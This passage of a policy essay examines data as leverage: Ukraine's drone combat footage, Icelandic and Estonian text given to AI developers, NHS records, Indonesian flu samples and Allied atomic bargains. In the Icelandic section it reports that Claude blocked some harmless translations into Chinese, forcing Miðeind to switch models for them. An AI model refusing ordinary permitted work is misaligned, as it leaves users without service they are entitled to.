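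Even so, the sale has not ended demand for Ukraine's platform. The 92 British companies applied three months or more after Enabled Intelligence announced its collection. Some may have applied because access was free or because they hoped to sell drones to Ukraine. Others may want footage from this autumn with labels that the army has checked, which a library of old video cannot offer. How well the American collection competes in two years will depend on whether Enabled Intelligence can keep getting new footage.

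### How long the leverage can last

In April 2026, before the British agreement and before the American collection went on sale, Steckler and Winter-Levy described Ukraine's offer as a model for other middle powers. They base their case as much on the terms of access as on the data. Partners cannot take the videos home, one centre in the defence ministry can change or withdraw permissions, and partners who leave lose access to both old and new footage. Ukraine also builds the cheap drones on which the trained models will run. The Ukrainian company SkyFall won the first phase of a Pentagon drone competition, while an earlier American programme that aimed for several thousand drones delivered only hundreds.

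They raise three objections to their own argument: combat data loses value as the fighting changes, the United States and Israel have combat data too, and synthetic data is improving. Their replies are reasonable for the near future. Most American and Israeli footage shows overhead surveillance or operations against much weaker opponents, while the Pentagon worries more about a large conventional war in which both sides have drones. Simulations also miss much of what happens in a real battle.

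The reply about ageing is weaker because it assumes that the war will continue. With a new drone design every six weeks, a model would have to handle eight or nine new designs a year. But a ceasefire would stop the supply of new footage, and Ukraine's partners could then train on the archive once and end the cooperation. The government should therefore use its strong position now to obtain things that will outlast the war, such as factories, trained engineers and its own copies of the models.

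The images also go out of date at different speeds. A tank filmed from above by a drone will look much the same in 2028, so a company that has trained a good tank detector may not need another million pictures of tanks. It will need new data when drones, decoys and jamming methods change. Ukraine's leverage has therefore grown more slowly than the number of recorded hits, since many of the new videos show the same kinds of target as the old ones.

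America's shortage of military data may not last either. Steckler and Winter-Levy quote a US Navy technology chief who complained that warships produce about 150 terabytes of sensor data a day and that the navy captures only a tiny part of it. They use this to show how badly America needs data from others, but the navy could also get far more data by storing what its ships already record. Such data would not replace footage of infantry dodging drones, but it would help with other military models.

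Russia also has data from this war. In October 2026 Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reported that the Russian defence ministry had built a service that gives drone developers data on how drones perform in combat. The United States cannot buy this data from Russia, so it changes little in Ukraine's talks with the Americans. China might be able to buy it, and if it did, Ukrainian data would give Western armies less of an advantage.

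Ukraine's larger difficulty is its dependence on its partners for arms. Denmark alone has allocated about €9.9 billion in military support since 2022, according to the Danish Prime Minister's Office (*Agreement on Enhanced Defence and Security Cooperation between Ukraine and Denmark*). If Kyiv shut the Danes out of Avengers Labs, a small defence centre would lose a training platform, but Ukrainian soldiers would lose weapons if Copenhagen responded by cutting aid. Ukraine can therefore ask for more but cannot easily threaten its largest donors. Steckler and Winter-Levy accept this, describing Kyiv's immediate goal as keeping American military support and a place in the AI economy as a lesser concern.

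Ukraine has bargained harder where it depends less on the other side. Zelensky has demanded large sums and technology from Gulf states in return for help against Iranian drones. This fits the theory better than the agreements with Britain and Denmark do, because the Gulf states needed help urgently and Ukraine could manage without a deal.

The evidence so far supports a narrower conclusion than Steckler and Winter-Levy's. Ukraine's data attracts drone companies and allied defence ministries, and probably will while the war lasts, but there is no sign yet that Ukraine can trade it for privileged access to frontier AI. Steckler and Winter-Levy see an opening because armed forces increasingly use large language models to rank targets and support decisions, and those models were trained mostly on data from the open internet. But five million pictures of tanks and drones would add little of the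 military knowledge these models lack. A language model would learn more from DELTA's records of what commanders knew, what they decided and what happened next. Those records are much more sensitive than the pictures, and an American developer would have to train its model on them on a Ukrainian server. Neither side has announced a plan to do this.

### Concerns about training weapons on combat footage

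The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to spare anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. United24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes automated targeting without human oversight. The outlet also reports that the footage shows drones attacking vehicles and people, including a soldier who jumps to escape and a driver who swerves. A model trained on such scenes may get very good at following a person who is running away, but its ability to recognise someone who is surrendering depends on how many examples it has seen and how the annotators labelled them.

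Ukrainian officials answer that a human stays in charge. Myronenko says the AI finds a target and recommends an attack, but the operator decides. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, wants systems that can explain their recommendations. The ministry's account of Avengers Labs makes the claim of human control harder to accept. It describes two common uses. In one, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight. In the other, a machine enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". Perhaps that logic requires an operator's permission, but the ministry does not mention it.

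False alarms also matter more as the models spread to other places. Suppose a system examines 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them military. If it detects 70 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilian ones, it produces 70 correct warnings and 99 false ones. Close to the front, where few civilians remain, the same system would produce far fewer false alarms. A British company that trains its model on front-line images and sells it for use around a city could therefore be selling a much more dangerous system than its test results suggest.

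The way Ukraine collects the videos could bias the archive. Units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for new equipment, so they have a strong reason to upload successful strikes and less reason to upload footage of a vehicle that turned out to be an ambulance, or of an attack that the crew called off. Brave1's specialists check that a hit happened, but a model also needs to learn when not to attack. Foreign developers cannot check the archive for such gaps themselves, because the controls that protect Ukraine's leverage also prevent developers from browsing the images. The ministry could let an independent team inspect a sample on ministry premises without giving up any footage.

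Partners share responsibility for how they use what they learn. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that, days after the August agreement, a defence source confirmed Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions". The joint declaration refers to safe and responsible use and to testing systems together, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The British government also wants the fibre-optic sensors to protect bases from "protestors" as well as spies, so a technology developed with data from a war will soon monitor civilians in peacetime.

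## Exchanges of language data, health records and virus samples

States and hospitals have traded civilian data for longer than Ukraine has traded combat images. Iceland and Estonia gave text to AI developers. British hospitals gave patient records to technology companies, and Indonesia withheld influenza samples in a dispute over who would get the vaccines. Most of these exchanges did not involve frontier AI, but several are old enough to show what the contributor still had some years later.

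### Icelandic in GPT-4

Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people, and most of them speak English or another second language, so an American developer would lose almost no customers by ignoring Icelandic. The government therefore began paying for text collections, voice recordings and grammar checkers in 2019, and released them under licences that let any company use them free, according to *The Icelandic Approach* (2024) from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs. In May 2022 Iceland's president, Guðni Jóhannesson, and its culture minister led a delegation to leading American technology companies. ArcticToday's *The land of AI and fire* quotes the president as saying that they did not go to beg but "came armed with enthusiasm, knowhow and data".

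OpenAI agreed to work with Miðeind, an Icelandic language-technology company. The Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic* (2023) called this "a major victory for the Icelandic language". In the first stage, according to OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, Miðeind assembled 40 volunteers to correct GPT-4. The model produced four answers to each question, and a volunteer chose the best one and edited it into an ideal reply, which OpenAI used for further training. Miðeind had earlier fine-tuned GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples with disappointing results, whereas the new method showed results with only 100. After one round, GPT-4 still made grammatical mistakes.

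By September 2024, Iceland had made more than 4 billion words of text available to OpenAI, along with tests of Icelandic. The ministry reports that OpenAI used the text in GPT-4 Turbo and in every model it had released since. Miðeind also showed OpenAI that its models split Icelandic into too many tokens. Because the amount of calculation grows with roughly the square of the text's length in tokens, a sentence that takes twice as many tokens in Icelandic as in English can need four times the calculation. According to the ministry, these exchanges helped improve GPT-4o, which has a larger and more multilingual vocabulary.

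Iceland's Writers' Union agreed that manuscripts of novels could also go into the collection, in fragments of about 500 words, in random order and without the authors' names. A model can learn literary Icelandic from the fragments but should not be able to reproduce a whole book or imitate a named writer.

### Whether the Icelandic text helped

Miðeind publishes model scores on Hugging Face, and the table shows three of its tests. In WinoGrande, a model has to work out which of two things a sentence refers to, so guessing scores about 50 per cent. In the inflection test, it has to give adjectives and nouns the right endings, and in the last test it answers questions about articles in the Icelandic Wikipedia.

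| Model | WinoGrande | Inflection | Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.0 | 39.1 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.8 | 76.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 87.8 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 45.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 55.1 | 55.2 | 21.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3 | 88.8 | 45.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.8 | 90.8 | 52.7 |

OpenAI's models improved greatly at Icelandic, but so did Anthropic's, and Anthropic had announced no such partnership with Iceland when it released these two versions of Claude. Anthropic may have used the same openly licensed text, or its models may have learned Icelandic as they got better at languages in general. Nobody has published an ablation, which would compare models trained with and without the Icelandic data to show how much that data helped.

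The improvement is probably real. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) examined samples from twelve Icelandic tests and found no severely flawed questions in WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted. Almost all the sampled questions in HellaSwag, which was machine-translated, were severely flawed. In another test, one answer used the Icelandic word for the bird instead of the country Turkey. A government that wants to know whether a developer has improved a model's command of its language should write the test itself.

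Iceland's experience since then shows that it has little control over how well new models handle Icelandic. Miðeind built its own translation service on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not on an OpenAI model. Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task* that the newer Claude 4 models were worse at Icelandic, while the older model was close to retirement. Claude also blocked some harmless translations into Chinese, so Miðeind used GPT-4.1 for those. It later moved the whole service to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had done better in a translation contest. Icelanders got what they wanted by using models from three companies, so for now competition protects them better than the partnership does. None of the three companies has publicly promised that its next model will be as good at Icelandic as its last.

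### Estonia offers its text to Meta

In February 2025 Estonia's justice ministry announced that Meta would get access to almost 4 billion words of Estonian. The country's public broadcaster, ERR, reported in *Estonia gives Meta access to 4 billion words* that the ministry changed the title of its press release that evening to state only that Meta was interested, and told a newspaper that it had made no separate deal. The text was open data that other developers could use on the same terms.

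Arvi Tavast, director of the institute that manages the collection, said in ERR's *EKI* that Estonia had spent years trying to persuade Meta to accept it. He said that selling the text had never been considered and that the state had no mechanism for it. Meta planned to spend $60 billion on AI that year, almost three times Estonia's state budget. IES Commentaries (2026) likewise explains that Estonia could not build a competitive model, so it had to get existing ones to learn Estonian.

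Tavast said the institute would rather support local developers, but saw an advantage in Meta's practice of publishing its models' weights. If Meta trained an open-weight model on the text, Estonians could download the model, whereas a developer of closed models would owe them nothing. Estonia could get something back this way without a contract, but only as long as Meta keeps releasing its models.

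Estonian researchers have since measured how much the text can improve a model. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 8.6 billion tokens from the Estonian National Corpus, mixed with about 27 billion tokens of English, computer code, mathematics and instructions. Its average score on eight Estonian tests rose from 54.0 to 69.5. Training on Estonian alone raised it to 64.1, so roughly a third of the gain depended on the other material. The mixture also limited the drop in the model's English score to 1.5 points, compared with almost 10 after training on Estonian alone.

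This is much better evidence than the Icelandic scores, because the starting model was the same each time. It also shows that Estonia could by itself greatly improve a model it had downloaded. But the model is tiny by current standards, and the result doesn't help Estonians who use a closed chatbot. Training repeatedly on the same Estonian text added little, so further progress probably requires new text. Uiboaed and Aedmaa's undated slides, *Advancing Language Resources*, report that the institute had collected 8.03 billion words towards a target of 15 billion.

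Other parties own much of the missing material. About 60 per cent of the collection comes from the media, and publishers objected when the justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, argued that AI systems should have free access to Estonian journalism. ERR's *Ministers rule out giving Estonian content to AI companies for free* reports that her colleague Purga insisted on copyright and licensing agreements and complained that Meta did business in Estonia without paying taxes. Large media companies then restricted access to their work in a digital archive, according to ERR's *Major media houses restrict access to their content in Estonia's Digar archive*.

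*Eesti keele digitaalne päästeoperatsioon* (Nisu and Vare, 2026) explains that Estonian research and heritage institutions may copy protected works to analyse them by computer, but no court has ruled on how far this permission goes or when a private company can benefit from it. Nisu and Vare work at the institute and want the state to treat the collection as a strategic resource. ERR's *Ministry mulling amendment to give AI access to public data in Estonian* describes a plan to change the law.

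### Whether these states wanted leverage

Iceland and Estonia gave away billions of words for nothing, but they could not have credibly threatened to withhold the text. Tavast thinks the big developers have already processed far more Estonian than his institute holds. Even if they hadn't, withholding it would have hurt Estonian speakers more than the developers.

Giving a developer free text can make sense for a country, as an invented example shows. Suppose adding good Estonian to a model is worth 20 to Estonia and brings the developer 1 in extra sales, but costs the developer 3. The developer would lose 2, so it won't add the language, even though the two sides together would gain 18. If Estonia supplies clean text and good tests that cut the developer's cost to 0.5, the developer gains 0.5. The free data subsidizes a service that the state wants and the developer would not otherwise provide.

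The Estonian critics are right about newspaper archives. An archive earns money for its owner, and a chatbot trained on it may take away readers. The state gets AI that is better at Estonian, while the publisher bears the cost. The government could pay publishers for the parts it wants to release, as it would for any other public service. It could also ask developers for things that are easy for them to provide, such as notice before they retire the model that is best at Estonian.

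### British hospital records

Technology companies want health records far more than they want Estonian-language data. The records held by Britain's NHS are the standard example of a valuable collection. England has more than 55 million people, and each patient's NHS number can link records from different clinics and hospitals over a lifetime. Researchers can therefore see what happened to people who changed doctors or stopped taking a drug, which an American hospital often cannot do. If one body controlled all the records, a developer that disliked its terms could not get the same records from a neighbouring hospital.

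Health records are held less centrally than foreigners often assume. Hospital trusts control their own records, and family doctors are legally responsible for theirs. In 2021 the government planned to collect family doctors' records centrally, but postponed the plan after more than a million people opted out within weeks. Companies have therefore made many of their agreements with individual hospitals.

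In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital group, began giving DeepMind the identifiable records of 1.6 million patients for Streams, an app that alerted doctors to acute kidney injury. In return the hospital could use the app free for five years. Britain's data protection regulator ruled in 2017 that the hospital had not told patients properly what it was doing. Google later took over Streams and announced in 2021 that it would close the app. The hospital had a useful tool for a few years but no right to keep it running. Streams used an existing NHS formula and no AI, so the hospital exchanged records for software rather than for a model.

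Moorfields Eye Hospital in London got better terms. From 2016 it gave DeepMind about a million anonymised eye scans, and in 2018 the two described a system that matched leading specialists at deciding which patients needed urgent referral. Moorfields would get free use of any resulting product for an initial five years, if the product passed clinical trials and won regulators' approval. It also kept the dataset that DeepMind had cleaned and labelled, whether or not a product appeared. In 2023 researchers from Moorfields and University College London released RETFound, their own open model trained on 1.6 million retinal images, most of them from the hospital. Moorfields has so far gained more from keeping the right to use its own scans than from the promise of a future product.

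Several NHS trusts supplied anonymised patient records to Sensyne Health, a British company, in exchange for shares. This gave them a binding return, but its value depended on the success of one company. Sensyne nearly ran out of money in 2022 and left the stock market, and the trusts' shares lost almost all their value.

Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a model called Foresight on de-identified health records from the whole of England, covering about 57 million people. They built it on an open model from Meta, inside NHS England's secure computing system, to predict what would happen next in a patient's medical history. In 2025 NHS England paused the project after family doctors' representatives objected that they had released the records for research on Covid-19 and had not been consulted about this use. The secure system kept the records and the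 model from leaving, but it was not a substitute for permission to use the records this way.

After a full training run, the next year's records would add little. If the archive held 30 equal years of records, another year would increase it by about 3 per cent. In the scaling law used earlier, with b at 0.3, this would reduce the part of the error that depends on data by only about 1 per cent. Except where treatment changes quickly, the NHS should therefore expect to be paid once and should settle the whole price before training starts.

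### American health aid in Africa

Since late 2025 the United States has asked African governments for health data and specimens in return for aid. Under its new global health strategy, five-year agreements between governments replace many programmes run by charities and contractors. Kenya signed first, on 4 December 2025. The United States offered up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya promised to raise its own health spending by $850 million. More than a dozen other African countries, including Rwanda, Uganda, Mozambique, Cameroon and Nigeria, signed before the end of the month.

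A draft template from that November had asked governments to send samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens to the United States for up to 25 years, while the aid would last five years. It did not guarantee the countries a share of any vaccine or drug that American companies developed from the samples.

A consumers' federation challenged the Kenyan agreement within a week, arguing that it broke Kenya's data protection law. On 11 December, the High Court in Nairobi suspended the parts that would transfer personal health data, pending a hearing, but left the rest in place. The government replied that it would share only aggregated data that could not identify patients.

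In February 2026, Zimbabwe withdrew from talks on about $367 million of American health funding, objecting that it would have to hand over samples and data with no assurance of access to the resulting medicines. It had few other sources of funds on that scale, and its clinics stood to suffer from the decision.

Washington wanted early warning of outbreaks and a way to check how countries spent its money. It did not cite AI as a reason for any of these requests. But a government that signs a broad data clause may later find that the clause also permits training a model, unless it has excluded that use. The negotiations also show that aid can weaken a country's position, because a ministry that needs HIV drugs next month cannot hold out for a share of a vaccine that may not exist for ten years.

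### Indonesia withholds its influenza samples

Indonesia had made the same complaint as Zimbabwe nearly twenty years earlier. For decades, laboratories had sent influenza viruses to the World Health Organization (WHO), whose partner laboratories analysed them and passed suitable strains to vaccine makers. By early 2007 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. The Indonesian health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. The company had not needed Indonesia's consent, and Indonesia might not have been able to afford the vaccine.

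Supari stopped sending samples and demanded guaranteed access to the vaccines. She had leverage because the ministry controlled the samples and nobody could easily replace them. Vietnam and Egypt also had H5N1, but the virus was evolving separately in Indonesia, and a vaccine based on last year's strain from Vietnam might not protect against it. The recipients needed a continuing supply of samples, as with the combat footage from Ukraine.

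The American diplomat Richard Holbrooke and the journalist Laurie Garrett warned in 2008 that withholding viruses endangered everyone, Indonesians included. If H5N1 had begun to spread easily between people, foreign laboratories might have taken weeks longer to recognise the change and prepare a vaccine. No pandemic started in Indonesia during the dispute, but that was partly luck and does not show that the risk was small.

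Supari's defenders can point to the 2009 pandemic, which a different influenza virus caused. Rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance, and donated doses reached poor countries late. A polite request would probably not have changed this decades-old arrangement.

Indonesia got some help quickly. In 2007 its state vaccine maker, Bio Farma, was among six manufacturers in developing countries that received WHO grants to start producing influenza vaccine. A larger result followed in May 2011, when WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed to share viruses with pandemic potential, and manufacturers that receive them must sign a standard contract with the WHO.

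A vaccine or antiviral maker must accept at least two of six commitments. These include donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, reserving at least 10 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices, making similar commitments for antiviral drugs, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the WHO's laboratory network also pay the WHO a combined $28 million a year for preparedness.

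The yearly payments have already produced a return. The promised vaccines would arrive only in an influenza pandemic, and the last one began in 2009, so nobody knows whether a government would let doses leave the country while its own citizens were still waiting. Indonesia bore most of the diplomatic burden but gained no privileged position, since every developing country shares the benefit.

### The pandemic annex

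The 2011 framework covers only influenza and ties its contracts to physical samples. The second limit weakens the framework because a company can now design a vaccine without receiving the virus, using a genetic sequence from a public database, as Moderna did for Covid-19 in 2020. A country that controls its samples but publishes their sequences is in much the same position as a ministry that guards its records but lets a model trained on them leave the country.

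WHO members tried to fix both problems with the Pandemic Agreement of May 2025. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO and donate at least half of that share. Governments left the details to an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from their use, and the agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt the annex.

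WHO members have not yet agreed on the pandemic treaty's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, lists eight rounds of talks between July 2025 and May 2026. After the last round, WHO (2026) announced that its members needed more time, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, welcomed the extension but wants standard contracts covering both sequences and samples to be the annex's "legal backbone". Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* gives a more hopeful account, because negotiators now understand the technical problems better.

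The American agreements in Africa make the annex harder to conclude. If the United States can get samples directly from a dozen governments, American vaccine makers have less reason to sign a contract with the WHO, which the country left in January 2026. The African governments that signed have also given away part of what their negotiators in Geneva are trying to withhold.

### What went with a real return

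| Exchange | Could the recipient replace the data? | Who controlled it? | What came back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland and OpenAI | Partly, from the web | Nobody after open release | Better Icelandic, with no published guarantee |
| Estonia and Meta | Mostly | The institute and many publishers | Open models that Estonians can adapt |
| Royal Free and DeepMind | Yes, from other hospitals | One hospital | A free app until Google closed it |
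| Moorfields and DeepMind | With difficulty | One hospital | A cleaned dataset and a conditional right to a product |
| Kenya and the United States | Partly, from neighbours | The government, subject to the courts | Promised aid for five years |
| Indonesia and vaccine makers | Not for the current local strain | The health ministry | Yearly funds and contracts for vaccines in a pandemic |

Scarcity and firm control mattered when the contributor wanted something the recipient was reluctant to give up. Only Indonesia forced a change in the rules. Its virus samples were the hardest material to replace, and a single ministry controlled them. Applying the earlier tests for a useful dataset would also have singled out Indonesia.

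Binding terms did not reliably determine who benefited. Sensyne's commitment to give shares in exchange for health records was binding, but the shares became almost worthless. Iceland had no published guarantee and still got much of what it wanted, because a model that has learned Icelandic serves Icelanders as soon as OpenAI releases it. Indonesia needed a contract because a vaccine maker can use an Indonesian virus and sell every dose elsewhere. A state that wants guaranteed computing capacity or early access to a cyber model also needs a contract, because the developer can use its data without providing either.

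Six cases are too few to establish much more than this. Three features that are each present or absent can combine in eight ways, so at least two combinations have no case. People also remember these exchanges because something notable happened, and ministries that offered data and got no reply rarely announce it. The returns have no common measure either, since Icelanders can test a chatbot today, while Indonesia won't learn what its contracts are worth until the next influenza pandemic.

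## Holding the leader to its side of the bargain

The atomic bomb project of the Second World War is the best-documented case of weaker partners contributing to a leading programme in exchange for access. Britain contributed research and Belgium contributed uranium. Both had written promises from Washington but waited more than ten years for the cooperation they expected in return.

### From radar to the Quebec Agreement

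In 1940 German aircraft were bombing Britain nightly, and British factories could not build everything that British scientists had invented. Evanson's *The Tizard Mission* describes how Sir Henry Tizard, who had helped develop radar, led a team to the United States with blueprints and prototypes. The team's most valuable item was the cavity magnetron, which made radar small enough to fit in an aircraft. Britain wanted American industrial capacity in return. Churchill was reluctant to give such secrets away but desperate for help, according to WETA's *The Tizard Mission* (2015).

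The exchange worked quickly. A joint laboratory opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that year, and by early 1941 both countries had the new radar in their aircraft. The American forces wanted the same equipment, so Washington had little reason to hold back. But Roosevelt would not release the Norden bombsight, an American device for aiming bombs, unless Britain could show that the Germans had something similar, according to doc.surf's *Tizard Mission*.

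Atomic research went differently. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* recounts how a British committee reported in July 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible, and how Britain became the first state to decide to acquire one. Roosevelt proposed a joint project that autumn, but the British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm.

A year later the American project was far larger. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British work, called that work "a dwindling asset" and urged Churchill to use it while it still had value. But the Americans now thought they could manage alone, and they restricted the information they shared. Britain stopped sending scientists, and the Americans then ended the exchange. Building a bomb alone was a poor alternative for Britain. Its officials estimated that the work would take 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel,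 and would probably be finished too late to affect the war.

Churchill and Roosevelt settled the dispute at Quebec in August 1943. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) barred each country from using the bomb against others without its partner's consent. It also set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to supervise the work. British scientists joined the Manhattan Project, and four became group leaders at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

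The agreement promised "full and effective interchange" only in research. Information about large plants depended on separate arrangements that the committee had to approve, and the American president would decide Britain's share of any commercial benefits after the war. Britain's claim was therefore weakest for the information it would most need to build its own plants.

### Shut out in 1946, readmitted in 1958

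In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement" (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). Roosevelt told almost nobody about the agreement, and after his death American officials could not find their copy. Someone had apparently filed it with naval papers, thinking that "tube alloys", the code name for the atomic work, had to do with guns or boilers.

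President Truman signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945, but within months the American and British governments were arguing over what it meant. Arneson summarises the dispute for the State Department in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Clement Attlee, now prime minister, argued that Britain had given up its own atomic plants during the war and was entitled to American help in building them. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science. American negotiators also objected that a revised agreement might have to go on the United Nations' public register of treaties. According to Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*, Attlee complained that Washington would not even "proceed on the basis of the agreements previously reached".

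Congress then ended most of the exchange. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 made passing on "restricted data", civilian as well as military, punishable by death in some cases. Most of the legislators who drafted it had never heard of the Quebec Agreement. Brien McMahon, the senator who introduced the bill, told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if senators had seen the agreement. He may have said this out of politeness. In 1946 Canada had just uncovered a Soviet spy ring that included a British physicist, and many in Congress wanted to keep the bomb an American monopoly anyway.

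Britain still had uranium. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, so British stocks grew far beyond current needs while American plants ran short. This led the United States to resume negotiations. In January 1948 Britain let the United States have most of the ore and gave up the Quebec Agreement, including its veto over the bomb's use. In return, it got an exchange of information in nine areas, but only as far as each country's laws allowed, so the law that had shut Britain out still limited what it could receive. Arneson acknowledges that the United States shared less than Britain wanted.

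Britain secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb. It tested one in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb design in November 1957. Congress then amended the Act to help allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, and in July 1958 Britain and the United States signed a Mutual Defence Agreement to exchange nuclear technology and materials.

Britain probably had to show that it could manage alone before it could regain access, but nearly six years still passed between its first test and the agreement. Brown gives much of the credit to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, which made Americans feel vulnerable. Harold Macmillan, then prime minister, wrote to President Eisenhower within days to propose pooling their efforts.

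### What Belgium received for its uranium

Belgium ruled the Congo, whose Shinkolobwe mine held exceptionally rich uranium ore. In September 1944 the Belgian government agreed to deliver about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide to the United States and Britain. The *Memorandum of Agreement Between the United States, the United Kingdom, and Belgium* (Spaak, 1944) also gave the two buyers first refusal of all Congolese uranium until ten years after that delivery was complete. If they used the ore commercially as a source of energy, article 9(a) entitled Belgium to take part "on equitable terms". Belgium could not use the ore for energy without the buyers' consent.

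The buyers' duty depended on a technology that did not yet exist, and they controlled most of the research that might create it. By 1951 Belgium had been supplying uranium for years and was asking for its share. The US State Department replied in its *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom* that article 9(a) could not take effect for an appreciable time because nobody had yet achieved commercial atomic energy.

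They offered technical help and $8 million over four years towards a Belgian research programme. They expected to buy about 20 million pounds of uranium in that time for $68–78 million, so the $8 million added 40 cents a pound, or 10 to 12 per cent, to the price. They had also raised the basic price from $1.45 a pound in 1945 to $3.40, with a rise to $3.90 to follow, and had spent or promised $13 million on the mine and its surroundings.

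The two sides disagreed about how to value something with no market. The buyers started from the cost of production. According to another paper from the US State Department, Belgium objected that its deposits were limited and had no substitute, so a normal industrial profit was not fair compensation for using them up. Owners of scarce data can make the same argument about scarcity but not about exhaustion, because a health ministry still has its records after a developer has trained on them.

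Belgium signed a civil atomic energy agreement with the United States in 1955, but by then Washington was offering similar help to many countries that had sold it no uranium. In the late 1950s the buyers told Belgium that they would probably not want Congolese uranium after 1960, according to an American report in the archive of the advocacy group ICAAD. Belgium earned a good deal of money and received some research help during the years when its supply was irreplaceable, but it gained no lasting privilege.

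The Congolese fared worse. When Belgium asked for money for social programmes in the Congo, the buyers refused to link such aid to uranium. According to the US State Department's published record of the talks, a British negotiator, Sir Christopher Steel, remarked that research in Belgium seemed to benefit only Belgium. A government that trades rural patients' records for AI used in the capital may likewise hear that only the capital benefits.

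### Why radar succeeded and the later promises failed

Britain got something in return for its radar secrets within months, while both sides still needed each other. Under the atomic agreements, Britain, as the weaker partner, contributed first, and the United States promised help later in terms vague enough to reinterpret. By the time that help was due, the war was over, a new president was in office, and Congress was writing a law without knowing what the previous president had signed.

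Secrecy made this worse by keeping the agreements from the legislators who might have honoured them. It also hurt the suppliers' governments at home. In a 1947 memorandum that Ambassador Kirk forwarded to Washington (*The Ambassador in Belgium (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*), the Belgian side worried about frequent questions in parliament and wondered whether the governments were exaggerating the need for secrecy, since everybody knew who bought the uranium.

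The comparison with AI data is imperfect, and several of the differences favour today's trailing states. Nobody could buy a bomb in 1946, but AI developers make money by selling access and compete for customers. Britain needed almost six years to build its own weapon, whereas a state that loses access to a closed model can download an open-weight one that is only months behind. A trailing state can also publish its agreement and ask both countries' legislatures to approve it.

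Other differences favour the leader. Britain brought some of the world's best physicists and a share of the known uranium, and few datasets matter as much to a developer as these did to the Americans. Uranium is used up, but a developer can keep using a finished archive after a deal ends, just as the Americans kept Britain's early research after the exchange stopped. British scientists also took home knowledge from Los Alamos that later helped them build a British bomb, while a customer who uses a model over the internet learns much less about how to build such a model.

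### Treaty, memorandum or contract

Chatham House recommends that states aligning with a leader write access guarantees, data rules and the conditions for suspension into formal agreements between governments. Who can undo such an agreement depends on its legal form.

| Form | What speaks for it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty approved by the US Senate | Binds the United States internationally and survives a change of president | Congress can override it at home with a later law, and a president may withdraw |
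| Agreement backed by an ordinary act of Congress | Needs no two-thirds vote and can change the export rules themselves | A later Congress |
| Memorandum between governments | Quick, flexible and needs no vote | The next administration, or the same one |
| Contract with a developer | Precise, with damages that a court or arbitrator can award | Any government with power to forbid the service, or a company willing to pay the damages |

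A document's title reveals little about whether it is legally binding. Britain's treaty register, in the UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), lists the Quebec Agreement as a bilateral treaty, but that status did not help Attlee. The verbs and nouns are a better guide. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* on technology with a close ally, "Participants" have "reached the following understandings". Governments usually choose such words when they do not want legal obligations, and use "parties" and "agree" when they do.

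A treaty is the strongest form of commitment, but a state that needs a cyber model this winter cannot wait for Senate approval. For most states, the practical choice is a contract with the developer and a written commitment from Washington. If the deal is large enough, the state should also ask for legislation. Congress changed the law before the two governments signed the 1958 US-UK nuclear agreement, which has lasted more than sixty years.

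### Why a company cannot promise to defy export law

A contract cannot release a company from the criminal law of its own country. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, so no developer will keep a foreign ministry connected after an order like the one in June 2026. An American court would not force it to. Contract law generally excuses a party when a new government order makes performance illegal, and suppliers usually write the same excuse into their terms.

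A contract can send disputes to a tribunal in another country, such as Singapore or Switzerland. That tribunal might award damages, but it could not restore the service, because the developer's staff and most of its computers would still be under American jurisdiction.

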